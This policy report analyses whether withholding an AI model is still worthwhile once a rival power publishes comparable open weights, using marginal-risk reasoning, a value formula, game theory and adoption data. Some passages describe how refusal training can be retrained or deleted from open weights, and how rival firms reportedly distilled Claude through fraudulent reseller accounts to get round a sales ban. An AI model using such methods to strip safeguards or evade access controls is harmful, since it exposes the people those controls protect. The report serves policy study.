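# Holding Back an AI Model When Another Major Power Publishes Comparable Open Weights

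## What open release and restraint are, and how the question arose

A developer that has built a powerful AI model can publish it for anyone to download, sell access to it, or keep it back. Keeping it back means giving up revenue and influence, which developers and governments accept when they fear harm. For example, a model that is good at finding flaws in software helps people who break into computers as well as people who protect them. Restraint prevents less harm if a developer in another major power then publishes a comparable model, meaning one that gives its users roughly the same ability in the domain that matters. Anyone the cautious developer turned away can download that model instead. The United States and China now face the practical question of whether restraint is still worthwhile in that situation, and on what terms, though the reasoning applies to any pair of powers.

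### Weights, and what a person can do with them

A language model such as GPT or Claude relies on numbers called weights, which are set during training and encode much of what the model has learned. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* describes them as billions or trillions of numerical dials, which an algorithm adjusts as it works through vast amounts of text until the model can predict text and produce its own. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone with enough computing power can run and alter the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and either offers access through a hosted service or gives no one access.

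Publishing weights is technically simple. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, a page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, offers a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion weights for download, along with a few lines of code that load and run it. The main obstacle to using the model is hardware. At one byte per weight, the files take up about 2.8 terabytes, and running a model that large at a useful speed requires a cluster of specialised chips. People without such machines can rent them or buy access from a hosting company that has downloaded the weights. Before the release of an earlier Moonshot model, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Scientific American that he expected major platforms such as Databricks to offer it.

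News reports and politicians often call these models "open source", which is usually wrong. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) reserves that term for releases that also include the training data and code, so that others can study or repeat the whole process. Very few releases qualify. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none supplied the information about training data that the standard definition of open source requires. The distinction matters little for restraint, since people can run and modify a model without knowing how it was trained.

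Licences matter somewhat more, at least to companies. DeepSeek's licence allows nearly any use of its models, whereas Moonshot requires a separate agreement from firms that sell access to its Kimi K3 model and earn more than $20 million, according to Lambert. Lambert also says that courts have not tested many of these terms. A licence gives the developer grounds to sue, but it does not technically prevent a criminal or a foreign intelligence service from using the model.

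A downloaded model runs on machines the user controls, while a hosted model runs on the provider's computers, which receive the customer's requests and return answers. The provider can log, filter or refuse requests, suspend the customer's account, or change the model overnight. Some providers let customers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on chosen examples, but that also happens on the provider's computers and under its rules.

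Someone who has the weights can use the model without any of this supervision. A hospital can run it without sending patient records to an outside company. A small developer can adapt it to a minority language or to legal drafting without paying for the original training, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars for leading models. When Amazon (2026) announced its own open-weight model, it said it was publishing the weights because its customers wanted this kind of control.

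Developers train most models to refuse harmful requests, but someone with the weights can train that refusal away with a set of harmful examples, or delete the parts of the code that block such requests. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists both methods and adds that an attacker can study an open model at leisure to find weaknesses that similar closed models share. It also notes that many users lack the skill or the motive to do any of this, so the worry concerns a smaller number of determined people.

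Developers can leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that an attacker who retrains the model has less to bring back. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which such filtering resisted harmful fine-tuning ten times as effectively as defences added after training, though it may weaken some useful abilities. Moonshot says it cut hacking data before releasing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). It is uncertain how well such measures work outside the laboratory, because researchers still have no reliable way to test safeguards against an attacker who can retrain the model.

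Publication is also permanent. Hugging Face or GitHub can take down a page, which deters casual users, but anyone who saved a copy can still run it and upload it elsewhere. Fixing a published model is nearly as hard as recalling it. The provider of a hosted model can fix a flaw for every customer at once, whereas the developer of an open-weight model can only offer a new version and hope that people install it. Companies that have built the old version into their products inherit its flaws. A developer can therefore decide later to publish a model it has held back, but it cannot withdraw one it has already published. An agreement between states to stop publishing would likewise apply to future models and leave the existing ones in circulation.

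### Forms of restraint

In this report, restraint means a developer's or state's choice to withhold, delay or limit a model that it could release. These forms of restraint differ considerably in their drawbacks and in what they prevent.

The mildest form of restraint is to keep the weights private and sell access, as American companies generally do with their most capable models. The developer still earns money and sees what its customers do with the model, so it gives up relatively little, mainly the influence that comes from having the rest of the world build on its model. It can restrict access further by refusing some customers. Anthropic, for instance, does not sell access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere.

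A developer can go further and give access only to users it chooses, as Anthropic did in April 2026 with a model called Claude Mythos Preview. The developer gives up most of the possible revenue, but it knows who its users are and can pick those with a defensive purpose, such as firms that maintain widely used software.

Delay is harder to classify. Some developers stage a release, giving the model to increasingly large groups so that flaws are found while it still has few users. Others sell hosted access first and publish the weights later. Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23, 2026 and promised the weights by November 4 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Those twelve days of exclusive sales may serve only a commercial purpose. A delay works as a safety measure only if someone uses the time, for example to fix software flaws that the model can find.

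Finally, a developer can decline to release a model at all, while perhaps using it internally. This makes it hard for outsiders to know what exists. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compares open models with the best closed ones on public sale, and cautions that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Even this form of restraint depends on good security, because a thief who copied the weights would have everything a downloader has. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed and publicly documented theft of this kind as of December 2025, but doubted that AI data centres could withstand the best-resourced attackers.

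### Copying a model through its answers

Withholding a model's weights is different from withholding access to the model. A company that sells access to a closed model keeps its weights private, but competitors can still learn from the model's answers.

The technique, called distillation, trains one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. The competitor writes many prompts in the areas it cares about, such as programming or step-by-step reasoning, sends them to the stronger model and stores the replies. It then trains its own model, the student, to produce similar replies. The student has its own weights and never receives the original's, but it imitates the original's behaviour, more or less closely, in the areas the prompts covered. Distillation is common and often legitimate, since developers use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own large models. Outsiders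 can also distil a model using only its outputs. *DistillGuard* (2026), a study of defences against this practice, gives the early examples of Alpaca, Vicuna and WizardLM, small open models that gained substantial abilities from the outputs of commercial services.

Most such services forbid this in their terms of use, but enforcement is difficult. *DistillGuard* treats a distillation query as indistinguishable, to the provider, from a legitimate one. That seems right for a single query, but tens of thousands of variations on one prompt from hundreds of coordinated accounts form a pattern. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how the company looks for such patterns. By the time they appear, the provider has already sent many of the answers. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which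 it attributed to the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. The companies got around its ban on sales to China by using accounts supplied by resellers.

Three US security agencies have made a similar accusation. In a joint advisory on distillation, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accuse Moonshot of extracting a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, a closed Anthropic model, to train Kimi K3. Both Anthropic and the agencies have an interest in the matter, because Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and the US government regards China as a rival. The number of exchanges also doesn't show how much of a student model's ability came from them.

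Still, distillation affects what each form of restraint can achieve. If a developer sells a capability only under supervision, a competitor may distil part of it into a student model and publish the student's weights. People can then download some of what the developer had offered only as a monitored service, probably without the original safeguards. Keeping the weights private while selling to the public neither prevents this nor makes it much harder. Restricting access to a few trusted users does make it much harder, and releasing nothing rules it out unless someone inside leaks the outputs.

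### The releases, January 2025 to December 2026

Meta popularised open-weight language models with Llama in 2023. Later releases, most of them Chinese, gave the question of restraint its present form.

- In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that performed comparably to OpenAI's o1 on a number of benchmarks, by the account of Bengio and colleagues.
- In August 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight models since GPT-2 in 2019.
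- In April 2026 Anthropic, citing a leap in hacking ability, limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations that would use it to secure their software, an episode that Epoch AI reviewed that June in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*
- In June 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, released GLM-5.2 with open weights and a permissive licence, as Lambert records.
- On July 16, 2026 Moonshot announced Kimi K3, then the largest open-weight language model, according to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026), and it published the weights on July 27.
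- In December 2026 the strongest Chinese open-weight model, and the strongest from any country, is Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores 337 on the general index that Raschka uses, against 368 for the best closed model on public sale.
- The strongest American one is Amazon's Ergo, which scores 323 on the same index and whose weights Amazon published on December 1.

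## How to reckon what restraint is worth

Once a comparable model is public, holding back prevents less harm but still means giving up the benefits of release. Whether restraint is worthwhile therefore depends on how much danger a release would add, how long restraint would hold off that danger, and how the other power responds.

### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the danger that a release adds to what existing models and tools already make possible. The term entered AI policy in early 2024, during a dispute over open models such as Meta's Llama 2. Some researchers had shown that open models could give accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics. Others replied that anyone could find the same information on the internet. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argued that the dispute was so heated partly because the studies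 on each side had examined different parts of the risk, and they proposed a procedure in six steps:

1. Name the threat, and who would carry it out with what resources.
2. Estimate how much of this harm already happens without open models.
3. List the defences that already exist.
4. Gather evidence of what an open model adds.
5. Ask how easily new defences could deal with the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

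Kapoor's team checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six of them incomplete. They also applied the steps to two cases themselves. They judged the marginal risk of open models considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent, but low for automated searches for software flaws, since attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the new ones too. The second judgement was about the models of 2024, when the team knew of no attacker who had used an open model in this way. Two years later Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, so the team's judgement about software flaws has held up less well than their procedure.

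The value of restraint depends heavily on the baseline. An analyst can compare an open model with web search, with a hosted closed model, or with the open weights already in circulation. The last comparison matters most when a rival publishes. The NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications and information agency, adopted it in a July 2024 report on open weights. The agency counted a risk as marginal only if it met three conditions: open weights posed more of it than closed ones, powerful models posed more of it than other technologies or weaker models, and future releases added to what published weights already made possible. By the third condition, a strong Chinese model that anyone can download lowers the marginal risk of a similar American release, and it lowers the benefit of withholding that release by the same amount.

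The NTIA warned that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another one. Its *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* advised the government not to restrict open weights at that time, but to watch developments and keep the option of restricting some of them later. The Benton Institute's summary of the advice, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, lists the lag between a capability's appearance in leading closed models and in open ones as one of the things to watch.

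Marginal risk is hard to measure in advance. Researchers mostly study models already released, so the NTIA noted that evidence for withholding a model might arrive only after its weights were public. Bengio and colleagues add that a series of releases can create a large total risk even if each adds an acceptably small one, because each release raises the baseline against which the next is judged.

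Chinese developers use the concept as well. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) is guidance that the safety organisation Concordia AI wrote with Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.2. It recommends the most intensive testing and outside audits for an open release that exceeds the best closed models, standard tests for one that equals them, and lighter checks for one well below them. A follower that applied this rule would take more care when publishing a model stronger than any closed one than when catching up, so its caution would depend partly on the leader's progress.

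Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure is not enough to decide whether to release a model, because it leaves out the benefits of release and the downsides of withholding. A developer deciding whether to hold back needs to consider both, as well as time.

### A formula for the value of restraint

The following formula is this report's own illustration. It compares holding a model back with releasing it, when a rival is expected to publish a comparable one:

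value = h(L + d) + s·h(T − L − d) − cT

- h is the harm that restraint avoids each month while no comparable model is public.
- L is the number of months until one would become public if the developer did not hold back.
- d is any further delay that the restraint causes the follower, for instance because the follower has less to distil.
- s is the share of the monthly harm that restraint still avoids once a comparable model is public.
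- T is the total number of months considered.
- c is the monthly cost of restraint, in the same units as h.

The first term covers the months when restraint works fully, the second covers the months after the rival publishes, and the third subtracts the cost. The share s can be above zero because the rival's model may be slightly worse or harder for some people to run. The units are arbitrary, but a real calculation would have to measure lost revenue and prevented cyberattacks on one scale, which is probably the hardest part.

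Suppose h is 10, s is 0.1, T is 24 months and c is 2. The cost over two years is then 48, and the result depends on how quickly the rival publishes.

| Months until publication (L) | Further delay (d) | Harm avoided before | Harm avoided after | Cost | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 60 | 18 | 48 | +30 |
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 23 | 48 | −15 |
| 1 | 3 | 40 | 20 | 48 | +12 |

With a lag of six months, restraint is clearly worthwhile. With a lag of one month, its value is negative unless it also slows the follower, and three months of extra delay would make it positive. Each month of lag or delay adds 9 to the value, because restraint avoids 10 units of harm in that month instead of 1. If the rival published at once, the value would be −24, so with no further delay the break-even lag is 24 divided by 9, or about 2.7 months.

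Restraint can be worthwhile even with a one-month lag. If the share s were 0.3 instead of 0.1, its value would rise from −15 to +31. Whenever s·h exceeds c (here, when s is above 0.2), restraint is worthwhile even if the rival publishes on the first day. People who agree about the lag may therefore still disagree about restraint because they have different estimates of how much protection remains after the rival publishes.

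The formula also shows why the form of restraint matters. Selling access to a closed model keeps c small but may leave d at zero because of distillation. Serving only a few trusted organisations raises c and may also raise d. Restraint could even make d negative if the customers a cautious developer turned away funded faster work by its rival.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that the developer holds back for the whole period, even after the rival publishes, but in practice the developer could change course. With a one-month lag, restraint gains 8 in the first month and then loses 1 in each of the next 23. A developer that held back for one month and released when the rival published would end at +8 instead of −15. Holding back keeps this option open, which has value because publication can't be undone.

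Neither h nor c is likely to stay constant. A model that finds software flaws may be most dangerous in its first weeks, before anyone has fixed them. If h were 30 in the first month and 10 afterwards, a one-month lag would yield +5. c may rise as users build their products on the rival's model and become reluctant to switch.

Uncertainty about the lag is fairly easy to include. If lags of one month and six months are equally likely, the value is the average of −15 and +30, or +7.5. Uncertainty about the harm is harder to handle. A monthly figure of 10 could represent steady small losses or a small chance of one disaster, and people who accept the first may refuse the second. The formula also ignores whether one developer's restraint makes restraint more normal for others.

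Its most serious omission is probably the people who would use the model well, some of whom would use it to defend against attacks. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models this problem. When a developer withholds a model, skilled attackers and ordinary defenders both look for substitutes, through theft, distillation, resold access or a foreign release. Each group has its own constant chance per unit of time, λ, of finding one. If the model's usefulness to a group is q, releasing it adds q·e^(−λt) to that group's expected capability at time t, because e^(−λt) is the chance that the group would otherwise still lack a substitute.

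Commey's illustrative rates for finding a substitute are 0.95 a year for skilled attackers and 0.70 for defenders. After a year of restriction, about 61% of the attackers and 50% of the defenders would have one. If the model is equally useful to both groups, restriction then holds back the defenders more. The result reverses when defenders find substitutes faster. At rates of 0.2 for attackers and 1.5 for defenders, release helps attackers about 3.7 times as much as defenders. Casual criminals rarely look for substitutes, so a public release gives them almost the full benefit.

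A single figure for h does not show these differences. If a hostile state already has an adequate substitute, withholding the model does not limit that state, though it may still keep the capability from thousands of less able people. Commey finds that control is then justified only if the misuse and lasting losses it prevents outweigh the protection defenders lose.

Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, Commey compared four policies: controlled access, early access for defenders followed by publication, publication with safeguards, and publication with few restrictions. Controlled access was best in 25.3% of the cases where skilled attackers found substitutes most slowly and 12.9% of those where they found them fastest. The amount of casual misuse mattered more. Controlled access was best in 2.5% of the cases where such misuse was low and 38.2% of those where it was high. These percentages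 are not probabilities, and they depend a good deal on the analyst's choices. Widening the assumed ranges raised the overall share for controlled access from 18.3% to 32.3%. Still, the comparison suggests that the rival's speed is only one consideration, and often not the largest.

Early access helps a defender only if they put the AI model to use before the attacker finds a substitute and before the general release. If defenders take two years on average and attackers three months, Commey calculates that a one-year head start succeeds about 11% of the time, and that an unlimited one would do almost no better. With the standard rates in Commey's model, in which defenders need about five months and attackers about a year, the same formula gives a success rate of roughly 70%.

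*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), another formal model of release, also includes a constant cost for each period a developer withholds an AI model, like the term cT above. In the paper, defenders gain a lead only from a period of early access, because a complete embargo keeps the new AI model from them too. The formula's h is therefore higher for a developer that gives defenders the AI model during the delay than for one that keeps it to itself.

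### Restraint as a game between two states

The analysis so far assumes that the rival publishes on a fixed date. If each side is watching the other, the first side's choice may change that date. Game theory describes such situations with a table of outcomes. In the tables below, two states each choose whether to hold back or publish. The first number in each cell is state A's payoff and the second is state B's, with 4 the best and 1 the worst.

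In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does best by publishing while the other holds back:

| | B holds back | B publishes |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A publishes** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by publishing and 3 by holding back. If B publishes, A gets 2 by publishing and 1 by holding back. A therefore publishes in either case, and so does B. Each ends with 2, although each would have had 3 if both had held back. A promise to hold back does not help, since each side would gain by breaking it. For both to hold back, something such as a penalty for publishing has to change the payoffs.

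In an assurance game, each side prefers restraint if the other shows it:

| | B holds back | B publishes |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A publishes** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Here A does best by doing whatever B does. Mutual restraint and mutual publication are both stable, because neither side gains by switching alone. The outcome depends on what each side expects. With these payoffs, A should hold back if it thinks the chance that B will do so is above one half. If holding back alone had a payoff of 0 instead of 1, A would need to be more than two-thirds sure. Inspections and other ways of proving restraint can work here because they raise each side's confidence that the other will hold back.

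The physicist Joseph Rotblat's decisions in 1939 show how much can depend on beliefs about the other side. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) recounts how Rotblat realized that uranium could sustain an explosive chain reaction and at first decided to tell no one. When war broke out, he judged that Germany was probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which set off the British project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat.

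The payoffs in the formula help show which game applies. In one example, a state suffers harm of 10 a month whenever a powerful model is public, and loses 2 a month by holding its own model back. If the other state holds back, this state does better to hold back too, since it loses 2 instead of 10. If the other has already published, holding back prevents only 1 of the harm and still loses the state 2, so it does better to publish. This is an assurance game, because each state's best choice is to match the other. It becomes a prisoner's dilemma if being the only state to publish brings more than 8 a month in users and influence, since a state then does better to publish whatever the other does.

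If s is large enough, or the lag is long enough, the value of restraint is positive whether or not the rival publishes, so restraint is the better choice and neither table applies.

A company's incentives may differ from its government's. Commey models a private laboratory as counting all of its profit but only a share of the harm. If a company counted a tenth of the harm in the example, it would count 1 a month where its government counts 10. It would publish even if no other developer did, while its government would prefer mutual restraint.

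*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines a related choice, between racing towards superintelligence and pausing. It assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and varies the size of the leader's advantage, the winner's prize, the harm from a loss of control, and the uncertainty of the technology. Depending on these factors, both states pause willingly; both race, which happens most readily when they are nearly level; both would pause if they trusted each other (an assurance game); or the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it. A smaller prize makes a mutual pause easier to reach.

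These results carry over to open weights only in part. A loss of control over superintelligence would harm both states, which gives both a strong reason to pause. A published model that helps criminals may do most of its damage in one state, which leaves the other with less reason to hold back. But a state gains much less by publishing a model than by winning a race to superintelligence, so the temptation is weaker. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of strategic scenarios for testing language models, includes capability races that are prisoner's dilemmas and cases about adopting safe practices that are stag hunts, also called assurance games.

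It is also possible that neither side wants mutual restraint. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players choose between safe and unsafe development in each round. Each gets 2 points if both choose unsafe and 1 if both choose safe, so joint caution leaves them worse off in a single round. Game theorists call this a deadlock. The risk of losing everything changes the result over the whole race. Two players who always choose safe can expect 59 points each, while two who always choose unsafe can expect 68 multiplied by the chance of surviving. Mutual safety is therefore better once the risk exceeds about 13%, although unsafe remains the tempting choice in every round. By this logic, two governments that see little danger in publishing open weights have nothing to negotiate about. They may come to share an interest in restraint only as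 the models become more dangerous.

### One publisher is enough

The two-by-two tables treat each state as one player, but several developers in each may be able to build a comparable model, and only one of them needs to publish it. Copies then spread quickly. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people were downloading OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b more than 3 million times a month.

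In what economists call a weakest-link structure, the least careful member determines the result. The usual example is a low-lying island where each landowner builds a section of the dike, and the sea comes in at the lowest section, however high the others are. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, contrasted this with goods for which everyone's contributions add up and goods for which only the largest contribution counts. He showed that provision falls less far short of the best level under the weakest-link rule than when contributions add up. Nobody can leave the work to others, because a single low section floods its owner too.

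The same reasoning explains why harm alone produces an assurance game. If one publication is enough to cause nearly all the damage, a state that suffers from the damage has good reason not to be the one that publishes. *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (2025) identifies matching the lowest contribution among the others as the best reply in such games. Once one developer has published, then, the best reply for every other developer is to publish too.

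Uncertainty about where the danger begins makes cooperation harder. Carlsson, Ek and Lange (2024) ran laboratory experiments, reported in *One bad apple spoils the barrel?*, in which groups had to reach a target without knowing exactly where it lay. The uncertainty was especially damaging under the weakest-link rule, because the others could not make up for one person who contributed too little. Developers are in a similar position, since nobody knows precisely how capable a model must be before publishing it is dangerous, and the developer with the highest estimate determines what becomes public.

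The number of able developers also affects L, the time until the first of them publishes. Suppose each would take 12 months on average, independently of the others and with a constant chance of publishing each month. Their rates then add, as the rates for different sources of substitutes do in Commey's model. The average wait for the first publication is six months with two such developers, three months with four, and 2.4 months with five. In the worked example, the fifth developer would bring the lag below the break-even point of 2.7 months.

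This picture is somewhat too simple. The second and third publications can still do harm, because each new model may be better at some tasks or cheaper to run. Developers also aren't fully independent, since they learn from one another's papers and those in one country obey the same government.

### The unilateralist's curse

One might hope that careful developers would at least avoid publishing models that are clearly too dangerous. Bostrom and his co-authors show why this may fail even if every developer wants only what is best for everyone. They consider a number of agents, N, each of whom can take some action alone. The action would in fact do harm, but each agent has only an imperfect estimate of its value and acts if that estimate is positive. If each has a probability p of making this mistake, independently of the rest, then the probability that at least one of them acts is:

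1 − (1 − p)^N

Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. In one of their examples, the harm is as large as the typical error in an agent's estimate, which gives each agent about a 16% chance of wrongly going ahead. The chance of publication is therefore 16% with one developer able to publish, 29% with two, about 50% with four, and about 75% with eight. It rises because the decision falls to whichever developer has the most favourable view, even if no developer has become more reckless.

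Weapons secrets have become public this way. By the late 1970s, as far as anyone knows, four governments understood the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb and each had decided to keep it secret. Staff at the *Progressive*, an American magazine, believed nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War, so they pieced the mechanism together and published it.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which an agent who could act alone should become less willing to do so, until the group no longer acts too often. The agents can share their information, accept a majority vote, or each demand stronger evidence. In one version of the model, a lone agent should go ahead whenever the estimated value is above zero. With two agents the threshold rises to 0.54 times the typical error, and with four it equals the typical error. A developer following this rule would treat its rivals' decisions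 to withhold similar models as evidence that it had missed some danger.

The authors themselves concede that people who acted against the majority view have often done good, and cite Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, goes further and treats a general rule of conformity as one more obstacle to progress. It partly exempts subjects such as weapons technology, on the grounds that people already understand the dangers there and that well-meaning individuals acting alone play at most a minor part.

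That last point limits how far the curse applies to AI. A company may publish a model to win customers, and a government may encourage it to gain influence, even if neither has misjudged the danger. The formula for the probability still holds if p is the chance that a developer publishes for any reason. But the remedy changes, because a developer that publishes out of self-interest has no reason to defer to its rivals' more cautious judgement.

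A government can also reduce N by forbidding its developers to publish a certain kind of model and enforcing the ban, which replaces many separate decisions with one. In the example above, reducing eight independent decisions to two would lower the chance of publication from about 75% to 29%, if each government was as likely to make a mistake as a single developer. Bostrom and colleagues point out that obeying national laws can recreate the problem between nations, since the nation with the most favourable view of the action is the most likely to allow it.

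## The case that holding back is pointless or costly once others publish

Many people in American industry and government think that a developer achieves little by holding back once a comparable model is public, and that its country loses customers and influence. They make four independent arguments. The first is that people turned away by one developer will use the rival's model instead. The second is that the rival gains market share and political influence. The third is that broad access helps defenders and researchers, and the fourth is that the firms urging caution profit from it.

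### The July 2026 letter and its allies

After Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, news outlets reported that the Trump administration was considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models. On July 24 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, responded by sharing an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Nvidia, 2026). Its signatories argue that open weights let startups, universities and public bodies build on advanced models without training their own, force suppliers to compete, and free customers from dependence on one provider. They concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but oppose prohibition and warn that premature restrictions could "drive innovation overseas". *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* (Shepard, 2026) points out that the letter doesn't mention China.

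The letter's first version had 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Palantir, but neither OpenAI nor Google. TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta* (2026) lists OpenAI as a supporter at a time when Google had not yet signed. Both had signed by the end of the July 25–26 weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). By August 3, the copy on Microsoft's website had more than 270 signatories, including Amazon, but Anthropic did not sign.

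OpenAI and Google mostly sell closed models, and signing the letter did not commit them to publishing their best ones. The letter opposes a legal ban on open weights, and a company can oppose a ban and still withhold its own strongest model. The letter therefore only partly supports the case against restraint.

The US government had taken a similar position a year earlier. In its *2025 AI Action Plan*, it said open models had "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards in business and research. It left the decision to publish to developers but told agencies to create a supportive environment for open models.

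David Sacks, an investor and former White House "AI czar" who still advises the president on technology, goes further than the letter. The day after the Kimi K3 announcement, he warned that "the rest of the world won't play by our rules", according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). His targets included the push for federal agencies to approve models before release.

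### Users turn to the rival's model

In August Sacks wrote that restrictions on open models "would do nothing to stop Chinese labs from shipping the next Kimi", according to Benzinga's *David Sacks Says Restricting Open Models Won't Stop China* (2026). In the formula above, he takes both s and d to be close to zero, meaning that American restraint neither prevents much harm after the rival publishes nor delays the rival.

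His example was Harvey, an American company that makes software for lawyers. Harvey trained Kimi K3 further on legal data and named the result Tenet. Harvey says Tenet costs less than a quarter as much to run as the leading models. Harvey was able to build on a powerful open model even though American developers kept their best weights private.

Restrictions on one supplier can also seem arbitrary when others sell something similar. Engine's *Predicable, consistent policy and open source key to startup competitiveness* recounts that a government order in June 2026 took two Anthropic models offline for almost three weeks, although some observers thought other models on the market raised the same concerns.

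But Harvey's choice is weak evidence about attackers. Harvey is a lawful business with engineers, a specialist partner to help with training, and good reason to compare prices. An attacker needs a model that is good at the particular attack, a way to remove its safeguards, and either suitable hardware or a hosting company that won't notice the misuse. Anthropic made the same distinction when it argued against a ban on Chinese models, because the people it fears are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

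The displacement argument is strongest for skilled attackers. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, expects that limits on access would not keep advanced capabilities from sophisticated actors. The argument is weaker for casual criminals, who in Commey's model rarely look for a substitute. But they may not have to search hard for one, because volunteers repackage popular open models to run on ordinary computers.

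The argument also holds only if the rival's model is comparable in the domain that matters. Sacks based his July warning partly on Kimi K3's first place in Frontend Code Arena, which ranks models by how well they build the visible parts of websites and apps. A model can rank first there and still be worse than the withheld model at breaking into computers.

In June Sacks had put America "only six to nine months ahead of China", according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*, and argued for hurrying because every month counted. But if Chinese developers need six to nine months to catch up, American restraint works fully for at least that long. In the worked example above, a six-month lag made restraint clearly worthwhile. Sacks's displacement argument therefore holds only if the lead is much smaller than he described.

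### Market share, standards and influence

Even if restraint prevents some harm, the rival may gain the users. Companies that build products on a free model may later buy the cloud services, chips and support that suit it, and may then find it expensive to switch. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, compares this with how Huawei spread its telecoms equipment, and sums up China's approach as "Give the weights away, sell the stack around it, own the dependency." Daniels and Dohmen (2026), in the RAND paper *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition*, treat open models as a source of soft power and want the United States to do more to support its own.

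Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, a paper for a commission that advises Congress on China, warns that American developers could keep a narrow technical lead but lose the world's users and the ability to set technical standards and norms. Price is a large part of the appeal of Chinese open models. In January 2026, Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had the same score on a general index of ability, but Kimi cost $1.20 per million tokens (the word fragments that models process), compared with $4.81 for GPT-5.2.

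*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at MIT, Hugging Face and other institutions, provides the best-known adoption figures. It uses Hugging Face's own download records, counts at most one download per user per day, and excludes models with fewer than 200 downloads. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, those from Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of downloads and those from American developers for 15.8%.

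The national shares behind this lead of 1.3 percentage points could change considerably if each download were credited to the model's original developer. More than half of the downloads went to models uploaded by unaffiliated individuals or international online groups, and many of these uploads are altered or compressed versions of other developers' models. One of these groups, lmstudio-community, accounted for 16.4% of downloads, nearly as much as all Chinese developers combined.

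Later figures show a clearer Chinese lead. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 leading open language models and found that Chinese models had overtaken American ones in total downloads by August 2025 and were more than 400 million ahead by March 2026. Lambert and Brand's organisation, Interconnects AI, signed the industry letter, but their choice of what to count affects the result more than that affiliation does. Their totals start in November 2023. Longpre and colleagues went back to 2020, included older American systems that classify text and images, and found that American developers had 27.5% of all downloads and Chinese developers 6.3%.

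Luong instead uses the number of modified versions. Alibaba's Qwen family had more than 100,000 of these on Hugging Face by March 2026, more than any other family. The count shows that many people are experimenting with Qwen, but it doesn't measure how widely the modified versions are used, since each may have thousands of users or none.

Research papers are better evidence of how people use the models. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) examined which models scientists used. Among 2026 papers that used a single model family, 44% used an open-weight one, and Chinese models made up 60.5% of that open-weight use. Chinese open models therefore appeared in roughly 27% of these papers, and closed models in 56%. Qwen's share is much higher among papers that used several families, at 62%, but many of those papers only compare models.

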